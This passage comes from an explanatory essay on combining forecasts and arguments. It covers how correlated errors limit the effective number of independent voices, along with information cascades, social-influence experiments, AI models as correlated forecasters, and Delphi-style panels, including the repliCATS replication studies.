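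People may also avoid probabilities close to 100%, in which case the number of premises largely determines the answer. Someone who assigns 50% to every premise gets 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six. And the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it never looked attractive.

Carlsmith had listed all three problems in the report and accepted that the product is a lower bound, but would add only a percentage point or two for the missing routes. Carlsmith's main reply is that some claims require many things to be true, and that merging the steps hides this. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, which nobody should estimate in one step.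 If some common factor makes several premises likely to be true together, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate premise.

Soares suggested also writing the argument in reverse, as a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. This format lowers the estimated probability of survival in the same way that the original lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if some things on such a list went wrong.

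Some of the estimates fit Soares's worry. One reviewer's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but the reviewer's overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. This second gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because medians may not multiply correctly even when each person's numbers do, as the GDP example shows. Comparing each person's product with their direct estimate would be a better test.

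A direct estimate isn't obviously more trustworthy than one built from premises. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%, which is mildly reassuring, although Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in six premises. Using low and high estimates for the six premises gave answers between roughly 1% and 40%. Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood, and by May 2022 it had risen above 10%. Since the estimates are this unstable, it would be better to ask people for both kinds and see how far apart they are than to rely on either one.

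### Checking forecasts against votes on arguments

*Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (Irwin, Rago and Toni, 2022) proposes a way to collect votes and probabilities together and to block forecasts that contradict the forecaster's own votes. Its running example is whether Japan would cancel or postpone the 2020 Tokyo Olympics.

1. The group agrees on a starting forecast, such as 15%.
2. Someone proposes a new one, such as 75%, citing a poll in which most Japanese people wanted the event cancelled.
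3. Participants give reasons why 75% is too low or too high, then add arguments for and against each reason.
4. Everyone votes on these pro and con arguments, from 0 to 1. Nobody votes directly on the reasons themselves.
5. For each person, a formula combines the votes on the pro arguments for a reason, and separately those on the con arguments. Two votes v1 and v2 give v1 + v2 − v1·v2, and a third combines with that result in the same way.
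6. Each reason starts with a strength of 0.5 and moves toward 1 if the pro side is stronger or toward 0 if the con side is. If the pro side has 0.8 and the con side 0.4, the reason moves 40% of the way to 1 and ends at 0.7.
7. The person's confidence score is the average strength of the reasons to raise the forecast minus the average strength of the reasons to lower it.

The person's own forecast then has to fit this score. With a score of −0.5, it must be below 75% but no lower than half of that, 37.5%. Someone whose forecast fails the check has to change the forecast, change some votes or add an argument. When every forecast passes, the group averages them, giving more weight to people with better Brier scores.

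Karvetski and colleagues used an AI scoring system that checks written rationales for a similar inconsistency, such as describing an event as unlikely and then giving it a high probability. However, a forecaster who accepts bad arguments will still pass this check if their probabilities match those arguments.

Irwin and colleagues tested the method on four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments from 242 users. These users had never voted on arguments, so software inferred about 4,700 votes from their comments. Approval counted as 1 and disapproval as 0. When a user didn't mention an argument, which was by far the most common case, it counted as 0.5. The program moved any forecast that failed the check to the nearest value that passed.

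Brier scores improved in three debates and got worse in the fourth, from 0.174 to 0.216. The paper reports an overall improvement from 0.217 to 0.204. A plain average of the four debates reproduces the 0.217 but gives 0.214 for the new method, so the true gain may be smaller. The paper also reports an average reduction of 33%, which doesn't match the results for the individual debates, since even the three that improved average only 22%.

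It's also unclear whether the arguments caused the gain. The proposed forecast in each round was the average of users' forecasts from that period, and up to 82% of forecasts failed the check. Correcting them often meant moving them toward the average, which could improve scores whatever people thought of the arguments. The test didn't compare the method with simply moving forecasts toward the average.

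### Counting one argument twice

The formula v1 + v2 − v1·v2 gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. If a person thinks that two unrelated routes to disaster each have a 50% chance, they should put the chance of disaster by either route at 75%. But if the second argument only restates the first, two votes of 0.5 still combine to 0.75, and a third wording raises the total to 0.875, although nobody has learned anything. The method can't detect the repetition because it uses only the votes and the links between arguments, not the arguments' content.

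The extra wording also changes which forecasts pass the check. Suppose the proposed forecast is 40%, with one reason to raise it and one to lower it. The reason to raise it has a single pro argument, which the person votes 0.5 on, and the reason to lower it has no arguments. The person can then forecast up to 50%. Adding a reworded copy of the pro argument and voting 0.5 on that too raises the limit to 55%. In the test, people who said nothing about an argument were counted as voting 0.5 on it, so even arguments that people ignored strengthened a case.

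Overlap is common in real lists. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* warns that its entries often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. A reader who gave the danger in each of the ten arguments a 10% chance of causing catastrophe would get 65% from the formula. That is right if the dangers are separate, but if all ten arguments describe the same danger, the answer is 10%.

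Multiplying the probabilities of premises as if they were independent makes the conclusion seem too unlikely when the premises tend to be true together. Adding up arguments as if they were independent makes it seem too likely when several of them describe the same danger. Weighting forecasts by the number of reasons given can also count the same consideration more than once, and the votes of people who share sources may not be independent either.

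One remedy is to group arguments by what would refute them. On AI Impacts' list, the second species argument and the argument from competent agents with the wrong goals both depend on the premise that superior ability brings power over humans. A reader who stops believing this should discount both. The argument that AI will speed up the invention of catastrophic weapons would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on AI taking control of anything. If a reader accepts all three, counting them as two arguments would be more accurate.

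## Counting independent voices when people share sources or see each other's votes

People's judgments overlap, as arguments do. The effective number of voices measures this overlap as the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the group's.

### From a correlation to a number of voices

Suppose n people estimate the answers to the same questions. Over many questions, each person's errors average zero, so the variance of those errors, σ², equals their average squared error. If the errors are independent between people, the error of the group's average estimate has variance σ²/n.

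Now suppose that every pair of people has errors with correlation ρ. The variance of the average then has one term for each person and one for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A group of m independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of voices:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. As n grows, m approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ.

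| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most surveys would be unable to detect, halves the value of a group of 100.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analyzed this problem for sources of information in general and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called it surprising how little one more correlated expert usually adds. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on surveys of people's preferences between AI answers, uses the formula to calculate how many people are needed for a given number of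 independent voices. Under its version of the formula, if the correlation is 0.1, it takes 9 people to get 5 independent voices and 81 to get 9, and no number of people is enough to get 10.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites earlier work that puts ρ, the correlation between the errors of two members of a crowd, at typically 0.1 to 0.3. If that holds for a contested forecast, the crowd's average is worth between 3 and 10 independent opinions, whether the crowd has a hundred members or a million.

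The correlation has to be between people's errors, because two excellent forecasters will agree on most questions by both being right, and neither is redundant. Measuring errors takes resolved questions, so nobody can work out ρ from a poll alone. Some applications don't clearly separate correlated errors from agreement. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, reports average correlations between judges of 0.49 and 0.71 on different datasets, which give ceilings of 2.0 and 1.4 voices. These seem to be correlations between the judges' scores, and judges would also agree if some answers were better than others. Still, the benefit of adding judges leveled off at about three.

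People's judgments can become highly correlated when they copy the same well-known person. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) analyzes a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. If everyone is equally accurate, the correlation between two followers is the square of that probability. Followers who copy the leader half the time therefore have a correlation of 0.25, and a forum of them is worth at most four independent voices, however many people it has.

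The formula also applies to yes-or-no votes, since the share of people voting yes is an average of ones and zeros. But it describes only how much that share would vary, and two groups whose votes are equally correlated can differ in how often their majority is right.

### Two clusters

In practice, some pairs of people make much more similar judgments than others. A cluster is a group of people whose judgments are more similar to each other's than to those of people in other groups, for example because they work at the same company or read the same blogs.

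Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between members of the same cluster and 0.1 between members of different clusters. Two clusters of 50 people have 10,000 ordered pairs if we pair each person with themselves as well:

- 100 pairs of a person with themselves, with a correlation of 1
- 4,900 pairs within a cluster, with a correlation of 0.6
- 5,000 pairs between clusters, with a correlation of 0.1

The average correlation over all these pairs is 0.354. The effective number of voices is 1 divided by this average, or 2.8.

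Suppose 400 more people join one of the clusters. The 500 people now form 250,000 pairs, of which 204,500 are between different people in the same cluster, 45,000 are between clusters, and 500 are each person paired with themselves. The average correlation rises to 0.511, and the effective number of voices falls to 2.0. The group's average is therefore less reliable than before, even though the group is five times as large.

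The larger cluster now has 90% of the votes, so the average mostly reflects the errors its members share. The votes still contain the same information, and averaging each cluster separately and then taking the midpoint would bring the count back to 2.8 voices. A later section covers such corrections. Recruiting from more clusters helps much more than recruiting more people. Ten people from ten different clusters would count as 5.3 voices, nearly twice as many as the original hundred.

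Some real clusters are less distinct than the ones in this example. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, measured the errors of 21 AI judges, some of which were the same kind of model with a different prompt. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges counted as about 2.6 independent votes. Using 21 judges from 21 different families, with the same correlation of 0.34, would raise this only to 2.7. Finding more clusters adds little when people in different clusters also share many of their errors.

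### The limit set by common evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a causal explanation for this ceiling on the majority's accuracy. If the facts affect people's opinions only through the evidence they share, a larger crowd reveals more precisely what people tend to conclude from that evidence, but nothing more about the facts. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence points a typical reader to the right answer.

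Suppose a statistical model of AI progress answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A thousand people with no other information read its output and vote, and each independently misreads it 30% of the time. The majority will almost certainly read it correctly, so it will be right about 80% of the time, the same as one person who reads carefully. No other way of combining the votes can do better, because the votes depend on the facts only through the model's output.

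The one use of the thousand votes is that someone confused by the output can learn from the majority which way it points. Similarly, a tally of votes on a difficult argument may be good evidence about whether the reasoning is valid, but it adds nothing to the shared evidence for the premises.

The earlier example of engineers and a planning document shows how the two ceilings are related. The engineers' personal errors were typically 4 months. If planning documents like theirs are typically wrong by 10 months in either direction, the shared error makes up 100/116 of the variance, so the correlation between the engineers' errors is 0.86. 500 engineers who read the same document then count as 1.2 independent voices.

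Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small AI models for rough estimates of 529 hard-to-look-up quantities and collected about 2.5 million answers. On any given question, the errors of two copies of a model were unrelated once their shared error was taken into account, as independence requires. But all the copies tended to miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, and this shared error accounted for 91% of the variance in the median model. Averaging 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

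Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say where the shared error comes from. Similar training text or misleading questions could produce it. Mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to be the main source, because removing the 5.5% of questions that looked suspicious made little difference.

### Lopsided votes

Among independent voters, a vote of 95 to 5 is more convincing than one of 70 to 30, but independent voters of middling accuracy almost never produce a vote that lopsided. If 100 people are each right 70% of the time, about 30 of them should be wrong. A vote of 95 to 5 means that the question was easier than it looked or that the votes were not independent. The first explanation is hard to believe when informed people are known to disagree on the question.

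*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how much disagreement to expect among independent advisers. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent 61% of the time, although the majority is almost never wrong. A narrow vote is still weaker evidence than a wide one. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

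Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how reliable unanimous answers are when judges' errors are correlated. Nine AI models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. They were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, with a ceiling of 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with Kohli's figure of 99.99% for independent judges.

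In that study, the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so the models may have been right in some of the cases counted as shared errors. Scoring against the human majority would also favor the human annotators. Kohli reports that their effective number of voices was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

### Information cascades

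So far, we have assumed that nobody sees anyone else's vote. When votes are visible, people can reasonably ignore what they know themselves, and their votes then add no new information to the tally. Economists call this an information cascade.

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, by Anderson and Holt (1997), has the standard demonstration. Urn A contains two light balls and one dark one, and urn B contains one light and two dark. The experimenter picks an urn at random. People take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. The announcements are public but the colors of the balls are not. One possible sequence goes like this:

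1. The first person draws a light ball and says A.
2. The second person also draws a light ball and says A.
3. The third person draws a dark ball. The two announcements imply two light balls, so the evidence is now two light against one dark, which favors A by 2 to 1. The third person says A.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have said A whatever the color. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third was, and also says A regardless of the ball.

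Everyone after that does the same. If 100 people in a row say A, that result is only four times as likely with urn A as with urn B, so their answers provide as much evidence as two light balls. If people go with their own ball when the earlier answers are tied, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn. If all 100 had instead announced the colors they drew, a simple majority would have identified the urn more than 99.9% of the time.

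Anderson and Holt ran the experiment with groups of six students and paid them for correct guesses. A cascade formed in about 70% of the rounds in which one could have started, and some cascades settled on the wrong answer. In the other rounds, a student trusted their own ball over the earlier announcements, which may have cost that student money but gave later students new information.

Voters on a website can usually see a running total instead of the order of the votes, and they can often read arguments as well. Both complicate the calculation. Still, a person who votes with the majority because it is the majority adds to the count without adding evidence.

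### Experiments with visible votes

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much a tally can change when people see the counts so far. The 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly split the others into eight separate "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

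The eight worlds had the same songs and the same kind of audience, yet they produced different hits. One song ranked 26th among people who saw no download counts, first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five for downloads. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs when people could see the counts.

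This experiment shows that a popularity ranking can depend heavily on who happened to vote first. A ranking that would change if the vote were run again can't be tracking the truth very closely. The experiment can't show that visible counts make people wrong, because there is no correct answer about which song is best.

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how a single early vote affects later votes. Over five months on a social news site, they gave about 4,000 randomly chosen comments an upvote as soon as they were posted, gave about 1,900 a downvote, and left the rest of the 101,281 comments alone. The extra upvote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it, and raised final scores by 25% on average. The extra downvote led to more downvotes, but also to enough corrective upvotes that it had no lasting effect.

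If the same happens on other forums, early votes will inflate scores more than they depress them, and an argument whose supporters vote first will have an advantage. However, the effect appeared only for comments on politics, culture and business, not for those on economics or information technology.

Neither experiment had right answers, but Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students factual questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of a border. The students were in groups of twelve, and each student estimated the answer to each question five times. Between rounds, some groups saw the average of their members' estimates, some saw every member's estimate, and some saw no estimates.

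When students could see other people's estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the groups did not become much more accurate. The truth was more likely to fall near the edge of the narrower range of estimates or outside it, so the students' agreement and confidence could mislead anyone relying on the result.

### Why influence sometimes helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They asked 1,360 people to estimate things like the number of candies in a jar from a photo, and then to revise their estimates twice. In decentralized groups, each person saw the average estimate of four contacts, and everyone had equal influence. In centralized groups, everyone saw the estimate of one person at the hub. The average estimate of decentralized groups usually became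 more accurate. Centralized groups moved toward the hub's estimate, which improved their average only if the truth lay in that direction.

The misled engineers can illustrate all of these outcomes. They estimated 24, 28, 30, 33 and 35 months, an average of 30, but the factory took 40. Suppose they now see each other's estimates.

| What the engineers do | New estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 27, 29, 30, 31.5, 32.5 | 30 |
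| The same, but the two most accurate don't move | 27, 29, 30, 33, 35 | 30.8 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the person who said 24 | 24, 26, 27, 28.5, 29.5 | 27 |

In the first row, the estimates converge and the average stays the same, much as Lorenz and colleagues found. In the second, the average improves because the people closest to the truth revise their estimates less, as Becker and colleagues found people tended to do in their groups. The third row shows a centralized group in which the person in the middle has an inaccurate estimate. If that person had said 35, the average would have risen to 32.5.

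So influence can help when everyone has a similar amount of it and the people who hold out know more than the others. The first condition probably fails on most websites, where a few people have large audiences and everyone sees the same running total. The second is plausible when people guess the number of candies in a jar, since someone who has counted carefully has a reason to be stubborn. On a contested forecast, people may also hold out because they have argued for a position in public for years, and none of these experiments measured whether stubborn people are more accurate in that case.

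The improvement in the second row is also small compared with the shared error. The engineers are still wrong by nine months, because nobody in the group had information that the planning document lacked.

### AI models as voters

People now ask AI models for forecasts, sometimes several models at once. Most of the evidence suggests that asking a few models is little more informative than asking one, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

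Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by now, for probabilities on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as 1.2 independent voices (Spiro says about 1.3). All three models' probabilities were also too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Part of the 0.77 correlation reflects how unpredictable the events were, not any flaw that the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who said 50% to everything would have a correlation of exactly 1, even on coin tosses, where 50% is the best possible answer. For the same reason, comparing the 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 cited for humans is risky unless the human studies used the same measure on similar questions. The practical conclusion about averaging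 still holds, since a second model with nearly the same errors can't improve the Brier score much.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions, giving each model the results of a search for relevant information. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. The researchers then tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination took two forecasts from a model they had trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

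Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and give no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

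The average of many models' forecasts can be less accurate than answering 50% to every question. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about questions from the prediction market Manifold, without letting them search the web. On the 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, their average had a Brier score of 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% (lower is better).

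A statistical model that learned from older questions how to weight the 15 forecasts did better, at 0.241, but this is only slightly better than answering 50% every time. It gave nine of the 15 forecasting models negative weights, so a high probability from one of those lowered the combined forecast. The size of a forecasting model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and hardly at all with its accuracy. That fits the results for Grok 4, though with only 15 models a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance.

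Letting the models discuss the question doesn't help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model revise their estimates after seeing each other's, three rounds reduced the spread within a team by 93%. Their shared error stayed about the same, and models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much. Someone who saw only the final answers would find near-perfect consensus, much like that among the Swiss students.

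Adding a model to a group of people can still be useful. Berger and colleagues compared human and machine decisions in six datasets. In five of them, two people agreed with each other more than a person agreed with the machine, after allowing for chance. The gap was largest in a forecasting competition where the machine was a simple statistical model of past trends. A machine presumably adds more independence the more its method differs from people's, so a language model that draws on the same articles they read may add less.

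Forecasters are also less independent if many of them consult the same few AI models before voting, because the models' errors then become shared evidence for the whole crowd. Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the AI models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both were moving toward the truth, and after controlling for that, Spiro found no clear effect of the models.

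This is weak evidence that AI errors haven't spread. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after the start of February 2023. ChatGPT was then two months old, and the three models whose errors Spiro was looking for did not yet exist. Few forecasters can have been relying on AI by then, so we can infer little from the result about forecasters today.

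Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were overconfident. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects, probably because the models learned from text by people who made the same mistakes. The correlation was −0.28 afterward, but with five subjects and only about 60 later questions, the change could easily be chance. If models inherit human errors, a forecaster who asks a model for a second opinion may get their own mistake back, even if no other forecaster has used AI.

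## Letting people exchange written reasons: Delphi panels

When people see only each other's votes or estimates, they can copy a number without learning why anyone chose it. In a Delphi panel, people exchange anonymous answers, usually with written reasons, and can then revise them. RAND, an American research organization, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to study whether experts agree. People who run a panel on a contested forecast usually also hope the exchange will make the forecast more accurate, but a panel can reach agreement without getting closer to the truth.

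A typical panel works like this:

1. Each panelist answers a questionnaire alone, giving a date, a quantity or a probability.
2. The organizer sends everyone the group's median and the range that covers the middle half of the answers. Many organizers also ask the people outside that range for their reasons, and pass these on without names.
3. Each panelist privately keeps or revises their answer.
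4. The organizer repeats steps 2 and 3, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.
5. The organizer takes the median or mean of the final answers as the group's forecast. Nobody has to agree with it.

### RAND's experiments

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reported a series of tests on university students. They were asked questions they could estimate the answers to but did not know, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students then saw the median and the range of the middle half of the first answers, and answered again. The new median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and equally accurate on 80. It improved on 64% of the questions where its accuracy changed.

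Thinking twice doesn't seem to explain the gain. In two experiments where students answered again without any feedback, the median improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16.

Still, the answers moved toward each other much more than they moved toward the truth. Dalkey described a "pull of the median" on each student and a weaker pull of the true answer. Students far from the median were the most likely to change their answers, but at any given distance from the median, those further from the truth tended to move more.

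The students who kept their first answers were more accurate on average than those who changed. In the earlier example, the engineers' average improved for the same reason, as the two most accurate engineers kept their first answers while others changed theirs. But the engineers' median stayed at 30 months because nobody moved from one side of it to the other. A median improves only if some people move past it in the right direction. Some of Dalkey's students did so, and Dalkey could not explain why.

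The engineers' estimates also show how convergence can mislead. Their range shrank by 27%, from 11 months to 8, but the error of their average shrank by only 8%, from 10 months to 9.2. Dalkey found the same thing in real panels. In the first round, the median tended to be more accurate when the answers were closer together, although the correlation was only .26. In the second round, the answers were closer together but the error had not fallen as much, so a given amount of agreement went with a larger error than in the first round.

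First-round agreement was a better guide to accuracy when combined with confidence. When students' answers were close together and their average confidence was high, the median was typically off by about 15%. When the answers were furthest apart, it was typically off by a factor of about three or more, whatever the confidence. Confidence was much less useful for choosing whom to believe. In every test, the subgroup of students who rated themselves more knowledgeable did no better than the whole group.

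### Reasons, percentiles and facts

Dalkey also tested whether reasons help. In one experiment, students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers explained them, and the whole group read a summary before answering again. A control group saw only the statistics. There was no sign that the reasons made the group more accurate, though an experiment with only 20 questions could easily have missed a small benefit.

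Dalkey suggested two improvements. One was to reduce the median's influence by telling each student only where their answer ranked in the group. The other was to give people facts, since the reasons in these experiments were only more opinions. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested both ideas in *The Delphi Method, IV*. Telling people their percentile worked no better than showing them the median and the range of the middle half of answers. Adding a relevant fact to those statistics made the answers significantly more accurate and led people to change more of them.

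This is some of the best evidence on what to feed back to a panel, but it probably overstates what an organizer could achieve on a contested forecast. The experimenters asked questions whose answers were already known, so they were in a good position to choose a helpful fact. On a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, people disagree about which facts are relevant, and an organizer who chooses one may push the panel in the wrong direction.

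### Who changes their mind

A panel improves only if people with worse first answers move toward people with better ones more than the reverse. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) treat whether this happens as the central question about Delphi, and suggest that written reasons should help. Two of the researchers, Gene Rowe and George Wright, have since the 1990s studied how Delphi panelists respond to each other.

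In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) studied panels forecasting Australian rules football and found that people with low confidence were more likely to change their forecasts. In the 2023 paper, the researchers add that the reasons people write in real panels like these are sometimes less persuasive than those in their later experiment.

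When less confident panelists defer to more confident ones, the panel's gain depends on how well confidence predicts accuracy. In Dalkey's groups, the correlation between the two ranged from .07 to .65, so the gain could be large or almost nothing.

The football study also measured accuracy in an unusual way, by comparing the forecasts with the expectations of expert sports pundits instead of the match results. This removes a lot of luck. But a "better" forecast in this study is one that agrees with the pundits, and on a contested question, people are partly arguing about whether to trust the experts.

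The 2023 experiment asked 252 participants ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory, and checked their answers against real outcomes. After answering, each participant saw between 6 and 18 answers from other people, with reasons, and could then change their own. The researchers always arranged for two-thirds of these answers to disagree with the participant. Someone who was right therefore saw a majority for the wrong answer, and participants could not infer the truth from the count. Any improvement had to come from the reasons or from what participants already knew.

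Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. About as many switched from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so there was no overall gain in accuracy. This held regardless of group size or the variety of reasons. Participants changed their answers less often in groups of 10 than in groups of 7, but more often as groups grew from 10 to 19. The researchers speculate that people weigh the arguments in small groups and follow the majority when there are too many arguments to read.

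The result is slightly more encouraging than it looks, because most participants were right to begin with. Suppose 70 people out of 100 start out right and 30 wrong, and six switch in each direction. Then 20% of those who were wrong have changed their minds, compared with 9% of those who were right. Something like Dalkey's pull of the true answer may have influenced people here too, but it was too weak to make the group more accurate.

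### Why reasons should help in theory

One strong argument for exchanging reasons is that they reveal when two people are relying on the same information. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which each expert's belief combines separate pieces of information, some of which other experts may also have. A forecast alone reveals only the total, but a full explanation lets the next expert see the individual pieces and ignore any that someone has already contributed.

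Suppose two analysts are forecasting whether a factory will open on time, and each would say 50% if they knew nothing about it. Each then learns two facts, such as that the steel has arrived or that the permits have come through. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that it is three times as probable if the factory will open on time as if it won't. Two such facts make the odds 9 to 1, so both analysts say 90%. Assuming that the facts are otherwise unrelated, the right way to combine the two forecasts depends on how many facts the analysts share:

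| Facts the analysts share | Different facts in total | Odds of opening on time | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One | 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| None | 4 | 81 to 1 | 99% |

A reader who sees only two forecasts of 90% can't tell which of the three cases it is, but can work it out if the analysts list their facts.

The model assumes that people explain themselves fully and that readers update correctly. The 2023 experiment casts some doubt on whether readers do update correctly. Some participants saw three different reasons for each answer, while others saw versions of a single reason, repeated up to 12 times. A careful reader should give much less weight to one repeated reason than to several different ones. Yet overall, participants were no more likely to change their minds when the reasons were varied.

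Explaining a forecast also takes effort, and people may not bother. Srinivasan and colleagues propose paying each expert according to how much their report improves the forecast of a supervisor, who promises in advance to ignore any report that comes without reasons. They prove that if the supervisor keeps this promise, it is in everyone's interest to be honest as long as the others are. Even without the payments, an organizer can adopt the rule of ignoring unexplained forecasts.

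### Panels of AI models

Many AI forecasting systems now use something like a Delphi panel. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study based on interviews with people who build these systems, found that one reason is that the default template includes a basic version of one. The study also describes builders trying to keep the models' first forecasts independent.

The design in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) follows the theory closely. Each AI model receives some documents shared with the whole panel and some that only it can see. The models then exchange arguments and the documents they cite, but never their probabilities, so they have no median to move toward. The system then averages the final forecasts and shifts the result toward "no", because exchanging evidence does not remove the models' shared overconfidence. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), by contrast,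 each model sees the others' probabilities and reasons, and is told not to feel obliged to change its forecast.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 "experts", all copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst. The paper credits the variety of roles with making the forecasts more accurate. That seems doubtful, because different roles don't give the copies different information. In the experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič described earlier, averaging 30 copies of a model reduced its error by less than 2%.

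### Predicting which studies will replicate

The largest recent tests of a Delphi-style method come from repliCATS, a project led from the University of Melbourne. Participants estimate the probability that a published finding in social science will replicate, meaning that a new study will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. These forecasts are a useful test of a panel because they are hard to make and researchers can check them.

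The project uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Participants first read the study alone and give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons. They then see each other's anonymous estimates and reasons and discuss them, including why they might be wrong. Finally, they each make a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these with a formula. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project assessed 3,000 claims this way in 18 months, and another 900 later.

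In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested the protocol on 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Five groups of five people assessed every claim. Their average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the claims. Always predicting successful replication would have been right for about half. After discussion, 254 individual estimates were more accurate, 121 were less accurate and 250 had not changed. The average Brier score improved by 0.03, and 20 of the 25 people became more accurate.

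These are good results, but the setting was favorable. Most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, and Fraser and colleagues note that some may have known the replication results, which were already public. The groups also talked face to face, so the results can't be credited to the written reasons alone.

A later test avoided the problem of known results and found no clear benefit from discussion. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) used the same protocol on claims from early pandemic research. Other teams then tried to replicate 29 of those claims in studies large enough to test them. Groups of experienced participants classified 69% of the claims correctly before discussion and 64% afterward. Groups of beginners went from 59% to 66%.

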